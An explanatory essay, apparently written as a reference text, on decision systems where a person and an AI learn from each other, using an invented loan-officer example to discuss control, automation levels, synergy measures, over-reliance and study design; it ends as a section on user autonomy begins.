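# Human control and autonomy in decision systems where people and AI keep learning from each other

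## What is a continuing human-AI decision system, and how does it differ from automation, human-in-the-loop and human-centred design?

In a continuing collaborative decision system, a person and an AI repeatedly make decisions together. Its designers intend the two to help each other improve, and the person makes the final decision. A bank might use such a system for loans, or a hospital for diagnoses. Ordinary decision-support software also advises a person who decides, but it stays the same until someone installs a new version, and nobody expects its users to learn much from it. A continuing system involves mutual adaptation, which means that the AI's behaviour and the person's skill or strategy both change over repeated interaction, each partly because of the other.

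"The person keeps the decision" can mean two things. The person may hold the decision right, which is the formal authority to make, change or refuse a decision. Or the person may have control, which is the actual power to determine the decision, the delegation of work and the way the AI adapts. An organisation can grant the right in one line of a job description. Control depends on what happens in use, and it can shrink over months while the right stays intact. (Autonomy, which means deciding competently and for reasons that are one's own, is more demanding than either.)

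### A year at a loan desk

In an invented example, Dana, a loan officer at a small bank, handles about twenty applications a week from small businesses. The bank has trained an AI on several years of old loan files. Dana and the AI review every application together for a year, making roughly a thousand decisions.

Each application sets off a fast loop. The AI reads the file and shows Dana an estimated chance of default, a recommendation, and the figures that most influenced it. Dana reads the file herself, calls the applicant if something looks odd, and approves the loan, refuses it or changes its terms. The bank stores her decision with the AI's advice. Months later, the bank learns whether the borrower has kept up the payments.

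The slow loop runs over the whole year. Every three months the bank retrains the AI on the new files, including Dana's decisions, the reasons she noted when she overrode the advice, and whatever outcomes have come in. Suppose she approved several seasonal businesses that the AI had marked for refusal, and most of them repaid. After the next update, an empty winter ledger counts less heavily against an applicant in the AI's estimates. Dana has also learned from those estimates that she used to give too much weight to how long a firm had been in business. But she has fallen into the habit of skimming the bank statements whenever the AI's estimate of default is low. This saves time, but whether it is a good habit depends on how often the AI is wrong about those files, and she now reads them too quickly to notice its errors.

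The bank finds out whether approved borrowers repay but never whether refused ones would have, so neither Dana nor the AI can learn from a mistaken refusal. If Dana follows the AI in refusing restaurants, no restaurant can prove them wrong, and the next version of the AI will have no new evidence against refusing them. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes Ensign and colleagues' simulation of predictive policing, which has the same structure. Each day a program sent officers to the districts where it predicted the most crime, and their reports of crimes discovered there went back into the program. It kept sending police to the same districts, and the simulated pattern of crime drifted away from the historical record. Ensign's team proposed a correction that made the program less likely to send officers back to a district as crimes discovered there entered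 the data. A bank could similarly approve a small random share of the loans it would otherwise refuse, though some of those borrowers would default.

Recent work commonly separates a fast loop from a slow one. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) reviews 50 works on AI that adapts to the people it works with, and bases its reference model on two timescales, with quick estimates that guide the next intervention and slower adaptation over repeated sessions. Few of the 50 works study the slow loop. Twenty-three have a single-shot design with no adaptation, 20 document adaptation on one side only, and 7 document it on both. Only 11 observe more than a single episode. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the works to cover the range of mechanisms, so these shares don't measure how common each design is among products on the market. Still, finding only seven cases of mutual adaptation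 in a search for adaptive collaboration suggests that the full arrangement at Dana's desk is unusual even in research.

### Automation

Automation means a machine does a task or makes a decision in place of a person. An automated loan desk would approve every application whose estimated chance of default was below a set threshold, refuse the rest and send the letters. Dana would work elsewhere in the bank, or answer complaints. The bank would judge the system by its default rate, its speed and its cost per application.

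Most real systems sit somewhere short of that, and the standard way to say where comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms on the sea floor. Operators saw poorly through murky water and their signals arrived late, so it made sense to let a computer on the vehicle act by itself for short stretches. The two engineers set out ten levels of sharing the work between person and computer:

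1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. It narrows the set to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
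10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for who decides. If Dana goes home early, the loan stays on hold at level 5, but at level 6 the bank pays it out.

The textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* says the scale was a reply to the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and was not intended in the original report as guidance for designers. Many people used it as guidance anyway. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) quotes Sheridan's later surprise at how seriously readers had taken the levels. Shneiderman also finds the same one-dimensional thinking in the six levels that the US Society of Automotive Engineers adopted for self-driving cars.

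Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. A designer can set a different level for each. At Dana's desk, the bank might automate the first function almost completely, since nobody needs to approve the retrieval of a credit record, and let the computer transfer the money once she has signed, while the choice stays at level 4. A system can therefore be heavily automated and still leave the decision with a person. Parasuraman and colleagues also observe that automation changes human activity and does not merely replace it, so even this older literature does not treat the person's role as fixed.

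Neither version of the scale records change over time. Dana's desk is at level 4 in both January and December, because the AI suggests and she decides. But she might disagree with a quarter of the suggestions in January and only one in a hundred in December. That could mean that the AI has learned her good judgement or that she has stopped using it, and the level would be the same either way.

### Human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop

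"Human in the loop" is probably the most common phrase for any arrangement that includes a person and an AI, but people use it for two quite different things. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes human-in-the-loop systems, in which the AI drives the process and a person labels, corrects or approves at set points, from AI-in-the-loop systems, in which the person drives the decision and the AI supports it.

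Natarajan and colleagues give two examples. In one, an AI recommends videos and people correct it when it shows something inappropriate. The AI takes the corrections into account when it decides what to show next. In the other, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a knee injury, and an AI points out that the patient has diabetes and suggests that she reconsider. The physician may reply that the pain is acute and relief comes first, or she may change the prescription because she didn't know about the diabetes. The two systems differ in who has authority, though they look alike from the outside because both take in human knowledge and update themselves. Natarajan and colleagues in effect test for this difference by asking what would remain without the AI. The physician could still practise, though more slowly or with less information, whereas the video recommender would no longer exist.

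At a human-in-the-loop loan desk, the AI decides ordinary applications by itself. When its confidence falls below a threshold, it queues the application for Dana, who approves or refuses it. Her decisions settle those cases and also become training data. They may be excellent, but someone else has chosen the threshold, and she never sees most applications.

According to Natarajan and colleagues, human-in-the-loop and AI-in-the-loop systems differ in control, sources of bias and evaluation. Bias in a human-in-the-loop system comes mainly from the historical data and the expert knowledge used to build the model. In an AI-in-the-loop system, bias can also arise when the person misreads the AI's output or believes it selectively. Accuracy and similar scores suit a system in which the AI decides, but when a person decides, they measure only one component. The evaluation must then also cover how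 the person uses the advice and whether final outcomes improve. For example, an AI with 95 per cent accuracy does little for Dana's borrowers if she disregards it when it is right.

The line between the two is not sharp, and the same paper describes them as nested. Detecting drug interactions is a well-defined task that suits automation with human correction, but it is part of general diagnosis, which does not suit that approach. In finance, the paper lists fraud detection as a task to automate, with people confirming what the AI flags, and investment advice as a task for collaboration. Dana's work is closer to investment advice, but it could well include an automated fraud check.

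A system can also shift from AI-in-the-loop to human-in-the-loop while it is in use. Cheng and Cheng (2026) argue in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* that this happens as AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only answer questions, gain the ability to act. At first, a person is in charge and an AI assists. Later, the agent makes the routine decisions and the person handles exceptions. In their proposed architecture, repeated human approval of similar actions may indicate that the organisation can safely automate them, while frequent overrides may indicate a need for tighter constraints. This rule is sensible if approvals reflect judgement, but at Dana's desk they may also reflect skimming. If so, her skimming would count as evidence for automating her decisions, and the desk would become human-in-the-loop without anyone having compared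 her judgement with the AI's.

A continuing collaborative decision system is always AI-in-the-loop, because the person keeps the decision. But Natarajan and colleagues' distinction does not by itself determine who learns. In an AI-in-the-loop system, for example, the model may never change and the physician may have ignored it for years. Natarajan and colleagues connect their idea to work on co-adaptation, in which a person changes the AI's behaviour and, in response, also adjusts how she uses it, her data and even her goals. A continuing system requires this co-adaptation.

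### Human-centred design

Human-centred design means designing a system around the needs, abilities and limits of its users, whether or not the users and the system learn from each other. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, places its origin after the Second World War, when engineers began fitting machines to operators instead of relying on training to fit operators to machines. For AI, he adds the condition that people should keep the leading role and the final decision, even when collaboration between people and AI runs both ways.

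The framework of Shneiderman gives this a geometry. The ten levels put human control at one end of a line and automation at the other, so that more of one must mean less of the other. He draws two axes instead, one for the level of human control and one for the level of automation, each running from low to high. Four regions result:

- With high automation and low human control there are airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers, which must act faster than any person could.
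- With low automation and high human control there are the piano and the bicycle, where doing it oneself is the point.
- With both low there are mousetraps and simple clocks.
- With both high there are digital cameras and surgical robots. A surgical robot automates a great deal, and the surgeon makes finer incisions because of it.

For poorly understood tasks in changing conditions, Shneiderman recommends high levels of both human control and automation. He also warns that too much of either is dangerous. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose designers believed that its automatic flight-control system could not fail, left it out of the user manual and did not train pilots to override it. As a remedy for excessive human control, he cites train systems that stop drivers from taking curves too fast. The textbook chapter *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*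 (2026) restates the two axes and stresses that the right position depends on context, including where human learning matters most.

Designers of a human-centred loan desk would start by sitting beside Dana for a week. They might learn that she negotiates the size of a loan more often than she refuses one. So they would build a screen that lets her change the amount, see how the estimated chance of default changes, and exclude a figure she knows is misleading for this applicant. The AI does more work than in the original example, and she has more say. But this design doesn't require either Dana or the AI to learn from the other, and the model could stay unchanged for ten years.

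With two axes, a person can keep the decision without accepting less help, which the ten levels seem to rule out. But the axes do not explain how a year of use might change a system's position on the diagram. Shneiderman does allow a task to move toward greater computer control as its contexts become standard, as they have for elevators, but that move happens because the task is better understood. In a continuing system, the position can shift because the person has changed, even if the task and the screen stay the same.

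He would also dislike the word "collaborative". Computers, he writes, "are not teammates, collaborators, or co-active partners", and designers who treat them that way will build worse tools and blur responsibility. Xu takes this concern seriously but still uses the word, on condition that people retain authority. For the present purpose, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because "collaborative" in "continuing collaborative decision system" describes a division of work. It does not imply that the AI has goals of its own or shares the blame when a loan goes bad.

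### The four compared

| | Who starts | Who decides | Who learns | What people measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | The machine, when a case arrives | The machine | Nobody has to; the owner may retrain the machine | Errors, speed, cost |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI, which calls on a person at set points | The AI, subject to the person's labels, corrections or approvals | Mainly the AI | The AI's accuracy and related scores |
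| Human-centred design | Whoever the users' needs suggest | Depends on the task; for consequential decisions, usually the person | The designers, from studying users; user and AI need not | Users' performance, safety, ease of use |
| Continuing collaborative decision system | Person or AI, case by case | The person | Both the person and the AI | The quality of joint decisions, and what each side can do after months of use |

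The rows overlap. Human-centred design is a method of building things, while the other three describe how a finished system works, so a continuing system can and should also be human-centred. All of them include some automation. Dana's computer, for example, fetches credit records without asking her. The human-in-the-loop desk and the continuing desk are the most alike, because Dana's decisions train the AI in both. The difference shows when she goes on holiday for a week. Most loans at the human-in-the-loop desk still go out as usual while a queue of odd cases builds up, but no loans go out at the continuing desk until a colleague takes over.

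A continuing system is most demanding in the last column. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) argues that collaboration with AI changes the conditions for its own success, since receiving suggestions and delegating tasks alter what people learn and how they rely on others. An evaluation therefore has to cover both what an interaction accomplishes and its lasting effects. The loan desk could have a good quarter even if its officer could no longer do the work alone. The choice of comparison also matters. Doing better than Dana without help is a lower bar than achieving synergy, the amount by which person and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

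### Where the idea comes from

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the hope of a lasting partnership between people and computers to two papers from the early 1960s. In 1960, J.C.R. Licklider imagined a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people set goals, form hypotheses and evaluate results, computers do the routine work in between, and a person thinks with a computer as with a colleague. Douglas Engelbart's 1962 report described the computer as one part of a larger system for augmenting human intellect, together with language, methods and training. Because the system included training, the idea that people must change was there from the start, alongside the idea that computers should help them. Tong reads the debate over whether AI should be a teammate or a tool as a continuation of the difference between these two papers.

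*The Future of Human-AI Collaboration* (Dellermann, Calma and colleagues, 2021) makes learning by both person and machine part of the definition of hybrid intelligence. It defines a hybrid intelligence system by three features. The person and machine perform the task collectively, so the activities of each depend on the other's. Together they achieve results that neither could achieve alone. They also learn continuously, with the system improving as a whole and each part improving through experience with the other. The paper therefore counts the learning of both person and machine as a measure of success, alongside their joint result. Its sample of seven applications includes asset management, start-up financing and AlphaGo, the program that learned the board game Go from human games and later played moves from which strong players learned new strategies.

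The definition of a continuing collaborative decision system differs from that of hybrid intelligence in two ways. First, hybrid intelligence does not specify who decides. AlphaGo's opponents, for example, had the right to decide only their own moves. Second, hybrid intelligence requires superior results, so the definition excludes systems that make their users worse, and those failures are overlooked. For studying control, it is better to define the system by what its designers intend and then find out what happens.

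Pedreschi and colleagues define human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and AI algorithms continuously influence each other. They consider this process across a society rather than in a single human-AI pair, and they mainly have recommender systems in mind. Users' choices become the data that train the recommender, the recommender shapes their next choices, and those choices train it again. This is a pure example of the slow loop at enormous scale, and it shows that people and AI can influence each other without anyone intending to teach or learn. It is not a decision system like Dana's desk, because it has no professional with a defined decision, a duty to make it well, and a right to refuse the advice. Pedreschi and colleagues set aside specialised tools such as medical decision support because they assist only in specific tasks.

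Their remarks on evidence still apply. They argue that studying such a loop requires a record, at every turn, of what the system recommended, how the user reacted and how the system was then retrained. Large platforms seldom publish any of this. A bank with one loan desk could record all three in a spreadsheet, which is one reason to expect better evidence from bounded decision systems than from social media.

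Other research communities developed similar ideas under other names. The closest to the system defined here is reciprocal human-machine learning, which Te'eni and colleagues proposed in 2023. *Socioduality* (2026) summarises it as treating domain experts and a learning model as partners in repeated cycles of feedback. Robotics researchers usually use the terms co-learning and co-adaptation. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* (Kumar, Chen and Wang, 2024) tabulates 77 reports and finds the vocabulary inconsistent. "Co" is used for both "collaborative" and "mutual", and some reports use "mutual adaptation" when only the machine adapts. Many of the reports concern robots, such as a simulated restaurant waiter that learns to interpret a customer's instructions, and several of the experiments had ten participants or fewer. When a robot and a person learn to carry a table together,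 they adapt to each other, but no one in the experiment is accountable for a decision.

### The objection that a learning loop is not oversight

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that "human in the loop" has become a phrase for making AI decision systems sound safe, much as "greenwashing" makes products sound clean. Part of the problem, they say, is that the phrase merges two kinds of loop. In a control loop, such as the one between an operator and an undersea robot, sensor readings travel one way and instructions travel back, normally changing what the robot does. In an information loop, a person is only kept informed, as when a colleague promises to "keep you in the loop", and normally does nothing in response. On an organisation chart, a reviewer who is only informed of an AI's decisions can look like one who controls them.

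They accept that one class of systems, interactive learning systems, contains a real loop in which people give feedback and the machine improves, and they cite the work of Natarajan and colleagues as an example. But they argue that learning loops are not designed to provide oversight, that such systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential contexts, and that the decision systems now in use apply models that had already been trained. They also doubt that renaming helps, because speaking of computers in the loop, as Shneiderman does, still reduces the many ways of combining people and machines to a position on a single circle.

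The loan desk shows why the first point is correct. When Dana writes in March that the AI misjudges seasonal firms, her note may improve the model in April, but it does nothing for an applicant the bank turned away in March. When she overrules the AI and grants the loan, that applicant gets the money, even if nobody ever retrains the model. A person can therefore have feedback that reaches the model without having authority over the case, or the reverse. If the definition mentioned only mutual learning, a bank could call Dana a partner while the AI made the decisions, so the definition must also include the decision right as a separate condition.

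The claim about deployment needs more care, because Wilson and colleagues argue for it without counting the systems in use. Recommenders that retrain on their users' choices are common, though few people would call choosing a film a consequential decision. Dellermann and colleagues also found business applications in finance that combine human and machine learning to some degree. The term "previously trained" is ambiguous too. Dana's AI is a previously trained model on any given day, since the bank updates it only four times a year. Her slow loop still exists, unless the updates make no use of her decisions or she has learned nothing from the AI.

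*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026), however, supports the critics' broader point, since it still treats learning in both directions between people and AI agents as a research agenda. It sketches how an agent might weigh the future benefit of explaining something to its partner against what is lost by not simply doing the task. It also warns that simulated partners cannot replace evidence from people about learning, trust or autonomy. Given this and the seven cases among Moghaddam and Alipour's 50 works, it is unsafe to assume that a product with a feedback button is a continuing collaborative decision system.

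Whether the label applies therefore depends on how the system is used. Someone must be able to say which of the person's decisions enter the training data, when the model last changed because of them, and what the person can now do that she could not do before. Without those answers, the system is AI-in-the-loop with a fixed model, and most of the available studies of people deciding with AI are of such systems. These studies are still relevant to control because a person keeps adapting to an AI that never changes, but they can show only the human half of the slow loop.

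## How is it judged whether person and AI improve each other?

Any test of whether Dana and the AI are good for each other starts with three scores on comparable cases: H for the person alone, A for the AI alone, and T for the two together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two ways of comparing them:

- Augmentation is T − H, the amount by which the pair beats the person working alone.
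- Synergy is T − max(H, A), the amount by which the pair beats whichever of the two is better alone.

Suppose Dana alone judges 78 of 100 test files correctly, the AI alone 86, and the two together 82. Augmentation is 4 and synergy is −4. The AI has helped Dana, but the bank would have made fewer mistakes using the AI alone. When the person is more accurate than the AI, max(H, A) is H, so the two measures are equal.

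Augmentation is enough for some purposes. Law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues point out, and then the AI alone is not a real alternative. In a continuing system the person keeps the decision by design, so negative synergy is roughly the accuracy lost through that design. A bank may have good reasons to accept the loss, but it can't know how large it is without testing the AI alone.

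The scores are hard to get because the bank can test only on loans it granted, and those results are a poor guide to applicants it would normally refuse.

### Why one measurement is not enough

Suppose the bank tests Dana, the AI and the pair every quarter, each time on 100 new files. All the numbers are invented.

| Quarter | Dana's overrides | H (AI switched off) | A | T | Augmentation | Synergy |
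|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 78 | 75 | 80 | +2 | +2 |
| 2 | 13 | 76 | 79 | 82 | +6 | +3 |
| 3 | 5 | 73 | 83 | 84 | +11 | +1 |
| 4 | 1 | 70 | 86 | 85 | +15 | −1 |

Dana became worse at her job over the year, but a bank that followed only T would miss this because it would see a steady rise from 80 to 85. A bank that ran a single test in the fourth quarter, with the AI on and then off, would correctly conclude that the AI adds 15 points to Dana's work, but it would also miss her decline. Augmentation grew by 13 points over the year, 5 from better joint decisions and 8 from her decline.

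Augmentation can grow even while the joint decisions get worse. In an example from *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems*, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 and the person's unaided performance from 80 to 70, so augmentation, the apparent gain from the AI, rises from 10 to 15. The AI alone scores 75 throughout. Synergy compares assisted performance with the better of the two unaided scores, which falls from the person's 80 to the AI's 75, so synergy stays at 10. Synergy is harder to inflate than augmentation, but it doesn't reflect the loss here either. The safest practice is to report H, A and T along with the differences.

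As the same paper explains, switching the AI off also has a limit as a test. It measures what Dana can do after a year with the AI, but not what she could have done after a year without it. If a comparable officer who never used the AI improved from 78 to 82, Dana's year with it left her 12 points worse off, although her own score fell by only 8. If that officer also fell to 70, perhaps because the economy changed and old rules of thumb stopped working, the AI may not have caused her decline. The comparison therefore needs people who spend the same period working, and learning, without the AI.

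### Appropriate reliance

The three scores don't explain why a pair does well or badly, so researchers also look at how the person responds to correct and incorrect advice. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is correct and overriding it when it is incorrect. Over-reliance is following incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice.

Suppose Dana and a colleague, Omar, each review the same 100 applications. The AI is right about 80 of them, and each officer overrides it 20 times.

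| | Officer follows | Officer overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80 files) | Appropriate: Dana 76, Omar 64 | Under-reliance: Dana 4, Omar 16 |
| Advice is wrong (20 files) | Over-reliance: Dana 4, Omar 16 | Appropriate: Dana 16, Omar 4 |

Dana and Omar both have an override rate of 20 per cent, but Dana makes 92 correct decisions and Omar makes 68. The AI alone would have made 80, so Dana's result is 12 higher than the AI's and Omar's is 12 lower. The range can be even wider. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and people who follow it two-thirds of the time. Their joint accuracy could be anywhere from one-third to 100 per cent.

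A very low override rate, by contrast, is informative. In a yes-or-no decision, each override changes the result for one file, so T can't differ from A by more than the share of files overridden. In the fourth quarter, Dana overrides the AI on one file in 100, so almost all of the pair's decisions are the AI's, even if Dana signs them. Since the AI scores 86, the pair can only score 85 or 87.

Even the two-by-two table leaves something out. When Dana follows right advice, she may have recognised that it was right, or she may have reached the same answer by herself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measure reliance against the correctness of the advice, and 20 of them deal with this problem by recording the person's decision before the AI's advice appears. Two further measures then become possible, and *Explain To Decide* (2023)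 sets out how to calculate them:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which she was first right and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

These measures help explain why synergy is hard to get from a strong AI. Suppose that on 100 files Dana and the AI are both right about 72 and both wrong about 8. The AI alone is right about another 12, and Dana alone about the last 8, so H is 80 and A is 84. She switches correctly in 9 of the 12 and keeps her correct answer in 6 of the 8, which is 75 per cent on both measures. If her answers on the other files stay the same, T is 72 + 9 + 6 = 87, and synergy is +3. Now suppose the AI alone is right about 16 files and Dana alone about 4, so H is 76 and A is 88. With the same 75 per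 cent on both measures, she switches correctly in 12 and keeps her correct answer in 3. T is again 87, but synergy is −1. Dana is as discerning as before, but she has fewer AI errors to catch and more good advice that she might reject by mistake.

Experiments that measure responses to right and wrong advice separately often find that people who seem to rely on an AI more appropriately are only agreeing with it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. But participants overrode wrong advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI is usually right, people who agree with it more often will score better, even if they haven't learned to spot its mistakes.

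The Google DeepMind study *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had online workers check the facts in sentences written by the company's Gemini models, and tested nine forms of help from an AI fact-checker. On the sentences where the AI was least confident, only one form improved workers' decisions when the AI's verdict was correct without harming them when it was wrong. It showed workers the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict. Workers given this evidence were right 79.3 per cent of the time when the AI was correct and 64.0 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 71.3 and 61.5 per cent for unaided workers. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right 86 per cent of the time when it was correct, but did significantly worse than unaided workers when it was wrong.

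### Signs that each side has learned

The main test of Dana's learning is her score with the AI switched off, compared with that of officers who never had it. But *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* points out that two people with the same unaided score may succeed on different cases, and the more valuable partner is the one who succeeds where the AI fails. If Dana's score rose from 78 to 80 because she had picked up the AI's strengths but become worse at judging seasonal businesses, she would be a better loan officer on her own but less able to catch the AI's mistakes. The bank should therefore also record her score on the files the AI gets wrong.

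The AI is judged by its score on cases that were not used to train it. The bank has to compare the AI's answers with what borrowers did, not with what Dana decided. An AI retrained on her decisions may only get better at predicting them, including her mistakes, and it would then agree with her more often without any improvement in lending.

The person and AI also need to be tested together on new cases. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) re-analysed an earlier experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions in two sentiment tasks and one logical-reasoning task, some of them with fixed AI advice and explanations. The original study had reported that people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. When the re-analysis treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, that result held for the sentiment tasks but not for logical reasoning. The advantage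 on logical reasoning may have been specific to the questions used.

The last sign is whether the pair's gain grows over sessions. The fact-checking study is unusual because it ran several waves of experiments with the same pool of workers. Their unaided accuracy rose from 75.1 per cent in the first wave to 82.7 per cent in the third. In the second wave, search results and quotations raised accuracy on the hard sentences from 69.3 to 73.3 per cent. By the third, they gave no significant benefit, and showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made workers less accurate than they were without help. An evaluation that ended after the second wave would have missed this change. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a "moving target". They compared waves and did not follow individuals, so part of the rise in unaided accuracy may reflect which workers came back,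 and practice alone could explain the rest.

### What the experiments have found

The best-known summary of the evidence is the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in units of their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (synergy, g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

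Synergy was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 for creation tasks such as writing. The figure for creation tasks rests on only 34 results and is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Synergy depended more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. It was +0.46 where the person was better and −0.54 where the AI was. One research team had used the same design for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73 per cent, people 55 and the pair 69. On bird photographs, the AI also scored 73, but people scored 81 and the pair 90. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves, though the arithmetic of Dana's 20 disagreements would produce some of this pattern even without that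 ability.

These experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, October 2026), a successor by the same three researchers, covers generative AI and uses AI agents to search the literature, select studies and extract the results. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Augmentation is 0.53 and synergy is −0.35. More capable AI has therefore not removed the problem, and it also raises the benchmark that the pair has to beat. The synergy figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Pairs did better where person and AI handled different parts of the task, but this is a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

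How favourable the clinical evidence looks depends on what the studies compared. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviews 140 studies published up to October 2025, and most of them report benefits from combining clinicians with AI, usually on short-term measures of a single task. Moghaddam and Alipour report that a 2025 analysis of 52 clinical studies by Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that full complementarity is essentially never reached. Results depended strongly on the clinician's expertise and on how the work was arranged, including when the advice appeared. Both findings can be true if most of the benefits are augmentation, meaning an improvement over the clinician working alone.

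A hospital may also want a third comparison, with the way it already works. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* cites the MASAI trial of breast screening, in which AI helped to decide whether one or two radiologists read each examination. Compared with having two radiologists read each one without AI, this arrangement cut screen-reading work by 44.3 per cent with a similar rate of cancer detection. That is a good reason to adopt it, but it doesn't establish synergy, because nobody compared the arrangement with the AI alone.

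Synergy does occur. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with one of two language models. People alone were right 55.5 per cent of the time, GPT-4o alone 71 per cent and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B 39 per cent. Working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama by 16. Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but the formulas used here define a gain over the person alone as augmentation. For Llama, synergy equals augmentation because the model did worse than the average person. For GPT-4o, synergy is roughly 8 or 9 points. People improved even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, where copying its answer would not have helped. Skill at working alone and skill at working with AI were only partly related,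 so the loan officer who does best alone may not do best with an AI.

In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues achieved synergy by dividing the cases between people and the AI. The AI alone judged 87.7 per cent of all sentences correctly. When people took over the sentences on which it was least confident, accuracy rose to 89.3 per cent, and to 91.3 per cent when they could see the AI's evidence. But this is a human-in-the-loop system, so a good synergy score is not evidence that people are in control, which has to be judged by separate criteria.

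The people in these experiments had little chance to learn, which is the more serious gap in this evidence for a continuing system. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, a median of 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback on whether a decision had been right. Ten of the 74 gave such feedback, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed from case to case. Synergy was −0.31 where people received explanations but no feedback, and +0.30 where they received both, although the uncertainty range for the second figure includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could explain this result.

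The negative averages are good evidence about people who have just started using an AI and never find out when it was wrong, but weak evidence about Dana after a year. However, she can't count on the improvement that Berger and colleagues hope for, because her feedback is late and incomplete.

### What a test of the whole loop would need

There is even less evidence on learning by both sides. Of the 50 works that Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed, 7 documented mutual adaptation and 11 observed more than one episode. Of the 20 that recorded adaptation on one side only, 12 recorded people adapting to the AI and 8 recorded the AI adapting to people. They conclude that almost no study measures whether adaptation improves synergy over time. They write that such a test would need at least repeated episodes with the same partners, a comparison at every episode with whichever partner does better alone,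 and a record of how reliance changes.

A bank with 60 loan officers could run a randomized trial. It would assign the officers at random to three groups of 20 for a year. The first group would work without AI, the second with an AI that doesn't change during the year, and the third with an AI that the bank retrains every quarter on the officers' files. Every quarter, the bank would test all 60 officers on new files without the AI, give the second and third groups another test with it, and test each version of the AI alone. Comparing the first two groups would show how working with an AI affects people, and comparing the second and third would show what changes when the AI also learns.

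Two additions would show who learned from whom. The bank could retrain a copy of the AI on repayments alone, without the officers' decisions and reasons. If the copy did equally well, the AI would have learned from borrowers and not from officers. The bank could also give everyone the same AI for a month at the end of the year. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* recommends a common final period because it separates the lasting effects of the earlier arrangement on people from the effects of the tool they are using.

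One officer would not be enough, because chance could easily produce Dana's fall from 78 to 70. With 100 files per test, the standard error of the difference between two of her scores is about 6 points. A thousand files per test would reduce it to about 2 points, but that is a year's work for her. Averaging over 20 officers, with 100 files each per test, would reduce it to about 1.4 points, not counting differences among the officers.

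The testing would also affect the result. An hour of judging files without the AI is practice, so officers who take the test every quarter may keep skills they would otherwise have lost. The bank could check for this by randomly varying how often officers take the test, but it would need more officers.

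## What does it mean for a user to keep autonomy and control?

The bank can't tell from a loan's repayment who really decided to make the loan. Suppose Dana approves a loan to a bakery on the AI's advice, and the bakery repays it. The joint decision was correct whether she studied the file or only signed it. Her autonomy depends on whether she judged the file competently and for her own reasons, and her control depends on whether she could have changed the result.

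Dana can have autonomy without control, or the reverse. If head office overrules her whenever she departs from the AI's advice, she may still judge every loan file well and for her own reasons, but she controls very little. If head office never interferes but she no longer understands the files, she controls each loan decision but has little autonomy in making it.

### Autonomy as competence and authenticity

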